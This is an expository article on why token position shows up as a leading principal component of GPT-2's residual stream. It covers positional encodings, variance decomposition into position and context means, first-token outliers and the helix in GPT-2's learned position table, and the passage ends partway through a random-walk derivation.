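# Token position as a leading principal component of transformer residual streams

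## The residual stream, token position and principal components

A transformer language model represents a text as a set of vectors, one for each word or word fragment, and updates them layer by layer to predict what comes next. In GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the direction along which these vectors differ most corresponds to a word's position in the text, while differences in meaning are spread over many other directions. This seems odd, because whether a word is the 300th or the 400th in a passage usually matters little for predicting the next one.

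Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2 and other models that add a position vector to each word's vector at the input. Gibson (2025) notes in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* that modern models no longer do this.

### What happens inside a transformer

GPT-2 takes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes four sizes of the model. The smallest has 12 layers and gives each token a vector of 768 numbers, while the largest has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. All four accept at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Most research on position concerns the smallest,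 usually called GPT-2 small.

Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its output to the token's running vector. Write $x_t$ for the vector at position $t$. At the input it is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the position, $x_t = e_t + p_t$. A layer then performs two updates:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(x_1), \dots, \mathrm{LN}(x_t))$$
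$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(x_t))$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream itself does no computation. Each part of a layer takes a linear projection of the stream, works on the result and adds its output back, which researchers describe as "reading from" and "writing to" the stream. Whatever enters the sum stays there until a later layer adds its negative. A position vector added at the bottom of GPT-2 can therefore still be present after the last layer (the 12th in the smallest model, the 48th in the largest) without any layer acting to preserve it.

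Elhage and colleagues also point out that, layer normalisation aside, one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. The individual coordinates of a vector therefore have no special meaning, and it makes more sense to look for meaningful directions.

Layer normalisation (LN in the formulas) rescales a vector before a layer uses it. It subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. GPT-2 applies it only to the copy that goes into each attention or feed-forward part, so vectors in the stream itself keep their full length. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) reports a gradual rise in average vector length across the layers of both GPT-2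 and Llama, Meta's family of language models. Because each layer normalises its input, its computation depends mostly on a vector's direction and very little on its length.

The basic design of both parts goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Its feed-forward part computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

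for each token separately. Each column of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron. The neuron's activation depends on how far the incoming vector points along that column, and the matching row of $W_2$ fixes the direction that the neuron adds to the stream. GPT-2 small has 3,072 such neurons per layer and uses a smoother curve than $\max(0, \cdot)$. Because the feed-forward part works on one token at a time, a neuron's activation can vary with position only if the vector at that token already carries position.

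Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads working in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head multiplies every token's normalised vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, divided by the square root of their dimension:

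$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A softmax exponentiates each of token $i$'s scores and divides the results by their total, which gives positive weights $w_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights, and a further matrix maps the average back into the stream at token $i$. When $w_{ij}$ is large, researchers say that token $i$ attends to token $j$.

In a model that predicts the next token, no token can attend to later ones. The causal mask enforces this by setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity when $j > i$, which makes the attention weight zero. The first token can attend only to itself, and the thousandth can attend to a thousand tokens.

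### How a model can receive position

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ does not take the positions $i$ and $j$ as inputs. Without a mask or position vectors, swapping two tokens only swaps their outputs, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" yield the same three vectors in a different order. Designers have supplied position information in several ways.

Vaswani and colleagues added a fixed pattern of waves to each token's vector at the input. For position $pos$ and a model whose vectors have $d$ coordinates,

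$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right)$$

Each pair of coordinates traces a circle as the position increases. The fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens, the slowest about every 63,000. They picked this form because they expected it to make relative position easy to learn, and the reason is school trigonometry. With $\omega$ for the frequency of one pair,

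$$\sin(\omega(pos+k)) = \cos(\omega k)\sin(\omega\, pos) + \sin(\omega k)\cos(\omega\, pos)$$

and similarly for the cosine. Moving $k$ tokens along is thus the same rotation wherever one starts, and a single matrix can carry it out.

The alternative is to learn the position vectors during training. GPT-2 and BERT, Google's 2018 model for analysing text, each have a table with one learned vector per position. Vaswani and colleagues also tried this and got nearly identical results, but they kept the sinusoids because those might extend to sequences longer than the ones used in training. A learned table has no vectors for positions beyond its last row, which in GPT-2 is the 1,024th. Nothing in the design constrains how the rows relate to one another, so any smooth or wave-like pattern in GPT-2's table is a result of training.

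Rotary encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues proposed in 2021 and which Llama uses, acts inside each attention head and leaves the input vectors unchanged. It splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. A dot product depends only on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them, so the rotations' effect on the score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ depends only on $i - j$.

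ALiBi ("attention with linear biases") subtracts a penalty that grows with distance from each attention score, giving $s_{ij} - m\,(i-j)$. The slope $m$ is fixed but differs from head to head, and heads with steep slopes concentrate on recent tokens. BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, uses ALiBi. Google's T5 similarly adds learned numbers to the attention scores according to relative position, as *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes.

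A designer can also supply nothing at all and leave the causal mask as the only trace of order.

Of these methods, only the learned table and the sinusoids add position information directly to the residual stream. Rotary encoding and ALiBi change how strongly tokens attend to each other. Position information can still enter the stream in such models, because attention outputs that depend on position are added to it. The causal mask alone can be enough. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports that vectors at nearby positions tend to resemble each other in models without any positional encoding, which could in principle make it possible to reconstruct a token's position.

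### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) helps us visualize vectors in 768 dimensions by finding the few directions along which they spread out most. It subtracts the mean of all the vectors, then picks the direction along which their projections have the greatest variance (average squared distance from the mean). This direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on for the remaining dimensions.

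Suppose that a model had two-dimensional vectors, and that one recorded two words, A and B, at three positions each:

| Position | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Early | (−2, −4) | (−4, −2) |
| Middle | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Late | (4, 2) | (2, 4) |

The mean is (0, 0). Each coordinate taken alone has variance 7, so neither looks more important than the other. But the two coordinates rise together, with a covariance of 5, and PCA works from the full covariance matrix

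$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 5 \\ 5 & 7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The principal components are the eigenvectors of $C$, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. Here the variance is 12 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 2 along the opposite diagonal (1, −1). Moving any word from early to late shifts its vector along (1, 1), and changing the word at any position shifts the vector along (1, −1). The first component therefore corresponds to position and explains 12/14, or 86%, of the variance, while the second corresponds to the word and explains the remaining 14%.

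"Variance explained" means this fraction, one component's variance over the total. A "leading" component is the first or one of the first few, ranked by variance. Many papers give singular values instead. For $n$ centred vectors, a component's singular value is the square root of $n$ times its variance, or about 8.5 and 3.5 for the two components in the example. Ratios of singular values are therefore closer to 1 than ratios of variance. In the example, they are 2.4 to 1 and 6 to 1 respectively.

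PCA returns unlabelled directions, so researchers have to colour the points by position, or otherwise compare the two, to learn what a direction records. It ranks directions by variance, not by their importance to the model's predictions. If the two words in the example were four times as far apart, the word direction would have variance 32 and would rank first, even though the position signal would be unchanged. Ning and colleagues caution that PCA's assumption that variance corresponds to meaningful structure can fail.

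Subtracting the mean can change the first principal component. Some researchers skip this step, including Ning and colleagues, who wanted to keep the origin in place. The first component may then mostly point towards the average vector. In the example, adding (20, −20) to all six vectors changes none of the differences between them, but without centring the first component would become (1, −1).

The other choice is whether to include the first token. In the middle layers of both GPT-2 and Llama, Ning and colleagues found that the vector at the first position is far longer than the rest. A few such outliers can dominate a PCA and hide the structure among the other vectors, so the researchers often left out the first position or scaled every vector to length one. A claim that position "dominates" GPT-2's vectors is much more interesting if it still holds after either step, since otherwise the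 result may only reflect the unusual first token.

### How the pattern came to light

People noticed wave-like patterns in GPT-2's position vectors before anyone studied them systematically. A Reddit post observed that many coordinates of these vectors look roughly like sine curves when plotted against position. Lukas Finnveden compared whole vectors and found that their similarity rises and falls periodically with the distance between positions, rather than declining steadily, as one might expect.

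Adam Scherlis noticed the same thing in December 2021, while exploring GPT-2 small's weights at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and published his notes a year later. Without running the model, he saw that the position vectors varied mainly in a distinct cluster of coordinates and stayed close to zero in the others. He also thought they looked vaguely sinusoidal. In July 2023 Adam Yedidia applied PCA to the table of position vectors and found that they trace a helix, which accounts for both the sine-like coordinates and the periodic similarity. Because both men studied only this table, which GPT-2 adds at the input, their work cannot show whether position outweighs content after the two are summed and pass through the layers.

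Jiajun Song and Yiqiao Zhong took up that question later in 2023 and extended the observation to a model's activations. They ran GPT-2 and other models on many texts, averaged the residual-stream vectors at each position and layer, and compared the spread of those averages with the spread of all the vectors.

In 2025, Ning and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens and Llama-7B on 64 passages of 2,048, all from books published before 1919. (They label their GPT-2 the "Large" version, but the 12 blocks they describe match GPT-2 small; the large model has 36.) For each position they averaged the vectors over passages and middle layers, reduced the averages to six principal components and plotted all fifteen pairs. GPT-2's positions form a clear curve in every plot. Averaging over passages removes most of the content before the PCA, so these plots show the shape of the position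 signal but not its size relative to content. Another of their plots gives better evidence of its size. For that plot, they fitted the PCA to the individual vectors from every layer, with content left in, and averaged only afterwards for display. GPT-2's position vectors still formed a plainly visible wave in each layer.

In Llama, by contrast, early positions form a long tail that runs into a dense cloud of later ones, and the pattern fades after the first few components. The tail might come from rotary encoding or from the attention outputs, which could grow more alike as each token averages over more predecessors. Ning and colleagues could not tell from the plots which of these was responsible, or whether both were.

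## How to measure what position explains

To weigh position against content, one first has to pull them apart. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, do this by averaging. Take $N$ texts of $T$ tokens each, pick one layer, and write $h_{c,t}$ for the residual-stream vector of text $c$ at position $t$. Then define

$$\mu = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \mathrm{pos}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \mathrm{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_{c,t} - \mu$$

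and put whatever is left over into a remainder, so that

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors. The position mean $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is what the vectors at position $t$ have in common across texts, and the context mean $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is what the vectors of one text have in common across positions. For GPT-2 small, Song and Zhong computed these from 6,400 sequences of 512 tokens, half the model's maximum length.

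The context mean mostly reflects topic. In passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, context means from the same document had an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for different documents. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The remainder contains everything specific to a single occurrence of a token, including which token it is. Song and Zhong say this part is not negligible but leave it largely unstudied.

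*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses a coarser split into two vectors. The positional vector is $\mu + \mathrm{pos}_t$, and the semantic vector combines the context mean and the remainder. The paper applies this split to queries, keys and values as well as to each layer's output.

### Why the variances add up

The method closely resembles two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which might split crop yields into an effect of the field, an effect of the fertiliser and a remainder. Here the two factors are position and text, and each measurement is a vector of 768 numbers. Repeated measurements would separate chance variation from position effects that differ from text to text, but each text supplies only one vector per position, so the remainder contains both.

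A similar measurement can be made with factors other than position. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses the task and the current token, and reports the fraction of variance that the two leave unexplained, which shrinks as the context grows.

The total variance is the average squared distance from $\mu$, and it splits exactly:

$$\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{c,t}\|h_{c,t}-\mu\|^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\|\mathrm{pos}_t\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\|\mathrm{ctx}_c\|^2 + \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{c,t}\|\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}\|^2$$

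Multiplying out the left side also produces cross terms, but they all vanish. For position and context,

$$\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{c,t}\mathrm{pos}_t\cdot\mathrm{ctx}_c = \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{pos}_t\Big)\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_c \mathrm{ctx}_c\Big) = 0$$

because the position means sum to zero over positions and the context means sum to zero over texts. The remainder sums to zero over the texts at any one position and over the positions in any one text, which removes the other cross terms.

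This measurement requires a balanced sample, in which every text contributes exactly one vector at every position. If the texts had unequal lengths, only the long ones would reach position 500, and the average there would partly reflect what long texts are about. Position and context don't need to point in perpendicular directions.

The same cancellation applies to the covariance matrices, so $C = C_{\mathrm{pos}} + C_{\mathrm{ctx}} + C_{\mathrm{resid}}$. PCA on the full vectors decomposes this sum, and its leading components therefore depend on the other two parts as well as on position.

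### Position share, variance explained and the top-direction ratio

Researchers report three different numbers for how much position matters, and it is easy to take one for another.

The position share is the variance of the position means divided by the total variance. It measures how much of the variation among the vectors is associated with position.

Running PCA on the position means alone gives the share of the variance among them that each component explains. Like Ning and colleagues' plots of averaged vectors, these shares describe the shape of the position signal, not its size. If three components explain nearly all of the variance among the means, the means lie close to a curve in three-dimensional space.

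The top-direction ratio, which Song and Zhong call the relative norm, compares the position means with the full vectors along one direction each. It divides the largest singular value of the position means, each repeated once per text, by the largest singular value of all the centred vectors. With $\lambda_1$ for the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix,

$$\text{top-direction ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_1(C_{\mathrm{pos}})}{\lambda_1(C)}}$$

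On OpenWebText, GPT-2's ratio averages 0.84 across layers and is 0.98 in the middle of the network. Squaring 0.98 gives 0.96, so the variance of the position means along their widest direction is 96% of the variance of the full vectors along theirs. This is not the share of total variance that position explains, because the comparison leaves out the other 767 directions. Song and Zhong write that position accounts for a significant proportion of the vectors, but the ratio cannot establish this, and their tables do not report the share.

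Suppose that position contributes a variance of 4, split equally between two directions, and that tokens contribute a variance of 9, spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. Position then explains 4/13, or 31%, of the total variance. Each position direction has a variance of 2 from position plus 9/768, or about 0.01, from tokens, while every other direction has only the 0.01 from tokens. The first two principal components are therefore the two position directions, even though tokens account for more than two thirds of the variance. The table adds two variations on this example.

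| Token variance | Position share | Top-direction ratio | Leading components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, spread over 768 directions | 31% | 0.997 | Two for position |
| 9, all in three directions perpendicular to position | 31% | 0.82 | Three for tokens |
| 900, spread over 768 directions | 0.4% | 0.79 | Two for position |

In the last row, position explains less than half a percent of the variance but still supplies the first two components, because the token variance has no preferred direction. The row above has a similar ratio, but its first component comes from token variance, so a middling value such as GPT-2's average of 0.84 is not enough to determine what the first component represents.

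Even when the ratio is 0.98, position may not rank first. If one content direction had variance 2.08 and position's best direction had 2, the ratio would be 0.98 and content would rank first. A value near 1 guarantees only that no direction has much more variance than position's best direction. Finding the actual ranking requires running PCA on the full vectors and checking which components vary with position.

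A probe can also recover position from vectors in which position accounts for little of the variance, so a probe's success is a poor measure of the position share. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) studied the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads after subtracting each token's average output. A linear regression on one head's outputs explained 56% of the variance in position ($R^2 = 0.56$), but GPT-2's position vectors explained at most 4% of the variance in those outputs.

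### Stable rank and the angle to context

Stable rank gives a rough count of the dimensions that the position signal fills. It is the total variance of the position means divided by their variance along the direction in which they vary most. Points on a straight line have a stable rank of 1, and points spaced evenly around a circle have a stable rank of 2, because they vary equally in two directions. The value is about 1.9 in most of GPT-2's layers.

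That is consistent with a circle but does not prove one, since variances of 2, 1 and 1 along three directions would also give 2. Adler and colleagues used a different measure, the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. It gives 2 for a circle and 2.7 for the three-direction case. They got 2.0 for 184 rows of GPT-2's position table, but a stretch that short may not have the same shape as the whole table.

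Song and Zhong also estimated that, on average, about 11 singular values of the position means stand out from noise in GPT-2. So about 11 directions carry a detectable position signal, but two of them account for most of its variance.

The position means in GPT-2 are also nearly perpendicular to the context means, with a cosine of about 0.05, or an angle of 87 degrees. Song and Zhong describe this figure as an average in one place and define it as a maximum over all pairs in another, where they give about 0.1 for random directions. If 0.05 is the maximum, position and context overlap less than random directions do. If it is the average, they overlap slightly more, since random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03.

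Perpendicular directions matter for PCA because they let it separate position and topic into different components. If the two shared a direction, a single component would mix them, and colouring the points by position would show only a blurred trend. The measurement covers only context means, so it doesn't show whether position overlaps with the token-specific content in the remainder.

### What to do about the first token

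Song and Zhong drop the first token of every sequence, and for GPT-2 this choice changes the result more than any other. Ning and colleagues found unusually long vectors at the first position, and their length doesn't depend much on the word there. When they fed each vocabulary entry to the model on its own, the vast majority produced very long vectors in Llama's middle layers. The vectors become long after a few layers and shrink again near the end.

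Mingjie Sun and colleagues described the underlying phenomenon in 2024 as "massive activations". As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarizes it, a few fixed coordinates take extreme, nearly constant values, mostly at the first token or at delimiters, and act as built-in biases for attention. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that these values often exceed ordinary ones by several orders of magnitude.

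This effect only distinguishes the first token from the rest, though it is arguably a position effect because it depends on coming first. If the first of 128 tokens were 60 times as far from the others' average as the others typically are, it would account for about 97% of the total variance and bring the top-direction ratio close to 1, even if the other 127 positions were indistinguishable.

Real models come close to this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measures how much of the variance in a model's middle layer lies along the first principal component, with and without the first token, using sequences of at most 128 tokens.

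| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token is enough to remove the dominant component in GPT-2, but not in every model. Llama normally receives a special marker at the start of each text, and without that marker the component remains even after the first token is dropped. In such cases one can drop tokens with unusually long vectors instead. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length, and the first component's share of the variance in an early layer fell from 99.7% to 2.9%.

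A component with 3.9% of the variance can easily be the largest of 768, so the 3.9% for GPT-2 is not evidence against a dominant position direction. Delisle and Tan also did not check what that component represents. Their sequences were short, too. The limit was 512 tokens, but up to 128 sequences came to only 12,831 tokens. If positions lay on a straight line, their variance over 100 tokens would be about 26 times smaller than over 512, so a position direction is hard to detect in short sequences.

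Sequence length also affects how much outliers matter, since one extreme token contributes a smaller share of the variance when there are more ordinary tokens. In the smaller Pythia-160M, with all tokens included, the first component explained 88% of the variance in 128-token sequences, 67% at 512 tokens and 33% at 2,049.

Song and Zhong found little position signal in the last layer and treated this as an artifact, but their average ratio of 0.84 for GPT-2 still includes that layer. Without it, the average would be 0.90.

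### Scaling and averaging

One can also scale every vector to length one instead of dropping the first token. The variances still add up, but they measure only differences in direction. Scaling also stops later layers, whose vectors are longer, from dominating a PCA that pools several layers. Ning and colleagues plotted GPT-2's positions with and without scaling and found the plots nearly identical, so the curve does not depend on differences in length.

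The order of scaling and mean subtraction can matter. Ning and colleagues scaled the raw vectors, which preserves each vector's direction from the origin. In a comparison of preprocessing methods, Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean vector before scaling, which preserves each vector's direction from the mean. If the mean vector is long, the raw vectors all point in roughly the same direction, and the two procedures can give quite different results.

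Averaging over texts before PCA has a much larger effect. If the texts are independent, averaging over $N$ of them divides the token variance by $N$ and leaves the position variance unchanged. In the last row of the worked example, position has variance 4 and the tokens have 900. Averaging over 128 texts reduces the token variance to about 7, so position accounts for 36% of the remaining variance. After averaging over 6,400 texts, it accounts for 97%. A plot of those averages would show an almost perfect position curve, even though position accounts for only 0.4% of the variance before averaging.

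The leftover noise also inflates estimates of the position share. With 128 texts, the position means in this example would have an apparent variance of about 11 instead of 4, and the estimated share would be 1.2%, three times the true value. To reduce this error, one can subtract the expected noise, use more texts, or fit a smooth curve. Adler and colleagues fitted a smooth curve for their attention heads, using a straight line, a parabola and four pairs of waves as functions of position. A smooth fit has far fewer parameters than a separate average for each position, but it would miss an abrupt change such as the one after the first token.

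### Place in the sequence and place in the document

The mean vector at a position can reflect regularities in the texts as well as the effect of position. If every sequence starts at the beginning of a document, early positions will contain many titles, names and opening phrases, and their mean vectors will partly reflect that content. Averaging over more documents does not separate the two effects, because token position and place in the document still increase together. Starting each sequence at a random point in its document would help.

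Random tokens are a more drastic control. A sequence of tokens drawn at random has no opening, grammar or topic, so any regular change along it must come from the model. Song and Zhong tried this with BLOOM, and its position means still formed a similar low-dimensional spiral.

They also measured smoothness by computing the cosine similarity between every pair of position means, arranging the results in a grid, and calculating how much of the grid's pattern the ten lowest-frequency waves account for. The share was 95.6% in BLOOM on random tokens. In GPT-2 it was 99.7%, and it fell only to 99.5% when the input was program code from GitHub. BERT reached only 70.2% on code, which fits its less regular position patterns. A small transformer that they trained only on addition problems scored about 50%, so high values are not automatic.

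These tests show that the shape of the position signal does not depend on ordinary prose, but its size relative to content is less stable. GPT-2's top-direction ratio, averaged over layers, drops from 0.84 on web text to about 0.66 on code. The random-token result for BLOOM also concerns shape. Random tokens are unlike anything in training, so they would be a poor basis for estimating the position share on normal text.

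### Position and slowly changing topic

A direction that drifts gradually through one document might track subject, style or format instead of position, since these can stay the same for hundreds of tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector lies in the space spanned by the vectors of the preceding 500 tokens. Position could contribute to that overlap, but so could anything else that neighbouring tokens share.

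Comparing texts helps to separate the effects of position and topic. Position 300 follows position 299 in every text, but topics differ between texts, so their effects largely cancel in an average over thousands of texts. In Song and Zhong's split, a topic that stays constant throughout a text goes into the context mean, and one that shifts partway through goes partly into the remainder.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of this slow variation depends on the document. They studied features, learned directions that each become active on certain tokens, in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They measured how long the following vectors stayed shifted along a feature's direction after it became active, then repeated the measurement on sequences spliced together from sentences of different documents. The shift faded faster in the spliced text,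 so part of the persistence came from the continuity of the document. In a version of the method that learns how long each feature should last, the slowest features predicted the current subject nearly as well as features the researchers picked using subject labels.

Splicing leaves token positions unchanged, so a signal that depends purely on position should remain, while one that follows the topic should change abruptly at each join. Luo and colleagues did not measure position this way, but the method would be a less disruptive control than random tokens because it keeps normal sentences and removes only the progression of the document.

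Position can also affect how widely the vectors spread without changing their average. Lubana and colleagues compared vectors at the same position across many texts and found that they fill more dimensions at later positions. The position means do not reflect this change in spread, so the position share can understate how much the vectors depend on position.

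## The helix in GPT-2's learned position vectors

*GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) compares GPT-2 small's learned position vectors with a simpler design. An engineer working by hand might reserve one coordinate for position, enter 0 for the first token, 1 for the second and so on, and leave the other 767 for meaning. The vectors would then lie on a straight line rather than a helix.

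Yedidia ran PCA on GPT-2's learned position vectors and found that three directions held about 90% of the variance. In those directions, the vectors trace a helix, with the earliest positions at one end and the latest at the other. The token vectors lie mostly outside these three dimensions, so adding them to the position vectors mixes the two signals very little.

Two rows of the position table do not fit the helix. Position 0, the first, lies far from the rest, and Yedidia left it out of every plot. Position 1023, the last, is also an outlier, and he did not know why. A much smaller model, with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, also has a helix in its position table, and its first and last positions are outliers too. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, the post that describes it, offers a guess that attention may have little use for the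 last position's vector because no token comes after it.

The earliest positions also stray from the helix in OpenAI's models. Dropping the first 100 positions removed this irregularity and substantially raised the share of variance in three dimensions. A separate PCA of those 100 positions showed them widely spaced, so their vectors probably use some directions that the later ones do not.

Yedidia repeated the analysis on nine versions of GPT-2: OpenAI's four sizes and five copies retrained by researchers at Stanford. Eight show a clear helix, while the largest, GPT-2 XL, shows only a vague one. The Stanford helices are less regular than OpenAI's and have more loops, three dimensions capture less of their variance, and dropping the first 100 positions hardly changes them. The two groups were trained on different collections of web text. Yedidia could not say whether this caused the differences,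 but they show that GPT-2's design does not fix the number of loops.

The rows also have similar lengths. Gibson plotted the lengths for the small, medium and large models and found only moderate variation after the first 100 positions, so most rows lie near the surface of a sphere around the origin. This alone is little evidence about the helix, because rows that all contained the same long vector would have similar lengths whatever shape they traced.

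### BERT and ALBERT

One commenter on Yedidia's post reported that the position vectors of Mistral 7B and Pythia 14M spread over all available dimensions, unlike GPT-2's. Another replied that both models use rotary encoding and have no position table, so the first must have plotted something else. GPT-2 can only be compared fairly with other models that learn a position table.

*Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure* (Wennberg and Henter, 2024) examines the position embeddings of twelve models with 512 positions each. Four are versions of BERT, and eight are versions of ALBERT, a lighter relative of BERT whose input vectors have 128 coordinates. The table gives the share of variance in the leading components for these models, along with Yedidia's figure for GPT-2.

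| Vectors | First three components | First ten components |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, positions | about 90% | not reported |
| ALBERT, positions | 27–50% | 68–100% |
| BERT, positions | 23–28% | 53–65% |
| Fixed sinusoids, 128 coordinates | 28% | 52% |
| ALBERT and BERT, words | 5–11% | 10–23% |

Position vectors take up fewer dimensions than word vectors in every model. Half of the variance among position vectors lies in 4 to 10 components, compared with 27 to 238 for word vectors. But a three-dimensional plot of BERT's position vectors would leave out about three quarters of their variance.

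The components still look like waves. In ALBERT they come in pairs with the same period, like the sine and cosine of one angle, so each pair traces a circle. Along the first two components of one ALBERT model, the position vectors make almost one full turn between positions 0 and 511. Other pairs turn faster, and the strongest frequencies in that model are 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over the whole range. As with the hands of a clock, the slow pair gives the rough position and the faster pairs refine it. GPT-2's helix has a single circle, and the distance along its axis shows how many turns are complete.

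Wennberg and Henter note that the ten or so components in ALBERT are close in number to the nine binary digits needed to number its 512 positions, and they suggest that each component might work somewhat like a digit. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because BERT also has 512 positions and ten components hold only 53 to 65% of its variance.

ALBERT's first and last position vectors are also outliers, and there is a good explanation. During training, one special marker always occupies the first position and another always occupies the last, so the model only ever uses the sum of each position vector and its marker's vector. Adding any vector to the position vector and subtracting it from the marker's vector would leave that sum unchanged, so training does not push these two position vectors onto the curve. This might also explain GPT-2's position 0 if a fixed marker usually appeared there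 in training, as Yedidia believed, but it cannot explain position 1023, where any token may appear.

Waves are common in learned position tables. "Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position" (Yamamoto and Matsuzaki, 2023) reports them. But a single helix that fits in three dimensions is mostly a feature of GPT-2.

Whether a learned position table forms smooth waves can depend on the model's design. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compares two text-analysis models with learned position tables. One reserves 48 coordinates for position, and two components hold 94.1% of the variance in its table, which is therefore close to a plane curve. Both components are slow waves, with at least 98% of their power in the four lowest frequency bands. The baseline model has no separate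 coordinates for position, and its table is far from a plane curve. Its first two components hold only 23.4% of the variance and are mostly fast oscillations, with less than 0.2% of their power in the low bands.

### Would any smooth curve look like this?

The waves could also come from PCA, which tends to return oscillating components when neighbouring points in a sequence are similar. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a demonstration of this effect by the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn, who called it "phantom oscillations". Shinn applied PCA to signals that were smooth, or that were shifted copies of one another, and obtained oscillating components even though the signals did not contain matching oscillations. Very different datasets can have nearly the same components, so a curve in a PCA plot is weak evidence of where the data came from.

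Song and Zhong prove a related result about position means. Let $G$ be the $T \times T$ grid of their cosine similarities, known as the Gram matrix. Then for any number of waves $k$ up to $T$ and any positive whole number $m$, there is a $k \times k$ matrix $B$ with

$$\frac{1}{T}\left\| G - F_k B\,(F_k B)^\top \right\|_{\mathrm{op}} \;\le\; \frac{6}{(8k)^m}\,\max\left|\Delta^{(m,m)}\tilde{G}\right|$$

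The columns of $F_k$ are the $k$ slowest cosine waves, so the left side is the error left after rebuilding the grid from those waves alone. On the right, $\tilde{G}$ is the grid extended by its own mirror images, which avoids artificial jumps at the edges. The operator $\Delta^{(m,m)}$ takes differences between neighbouring entries $m$ times in each direction, scaled for the length of the sequence. These differences are small when the grid is smooth. With ten waves and $m = 2$, the factor in front of them is 6/6,400, or less than 0.001.

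A few slow waves must account for nearly all of a smooth grid. In GPT-2's grid, the three slowest waves, which complete at most one cycle over 512 positions, account for 95.4%. The theorem shows that low dimension and low frequency follow from smoothness, so they are not separate findings. It does not explain why training makes the grid smooth.

Even smoothness is more than PCA needs. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what happens when a point simply wanders. At each step it moves in a random direction:

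$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

In a space with very many dimensions, the random steps are nearly perpendicular to each other. With steps of average squared length one, the dot product of $x_s$ and $x_t$ is then close to the number of steps the two points have in common, which is the smaller of $s$ and $t$. The principal components of such a walk are cosine waves. Over $n$ steps the variance along the $k$-th component is proportional to

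$$\frac{1}{2\,\big(1-\cos(\pi k/n)\big)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

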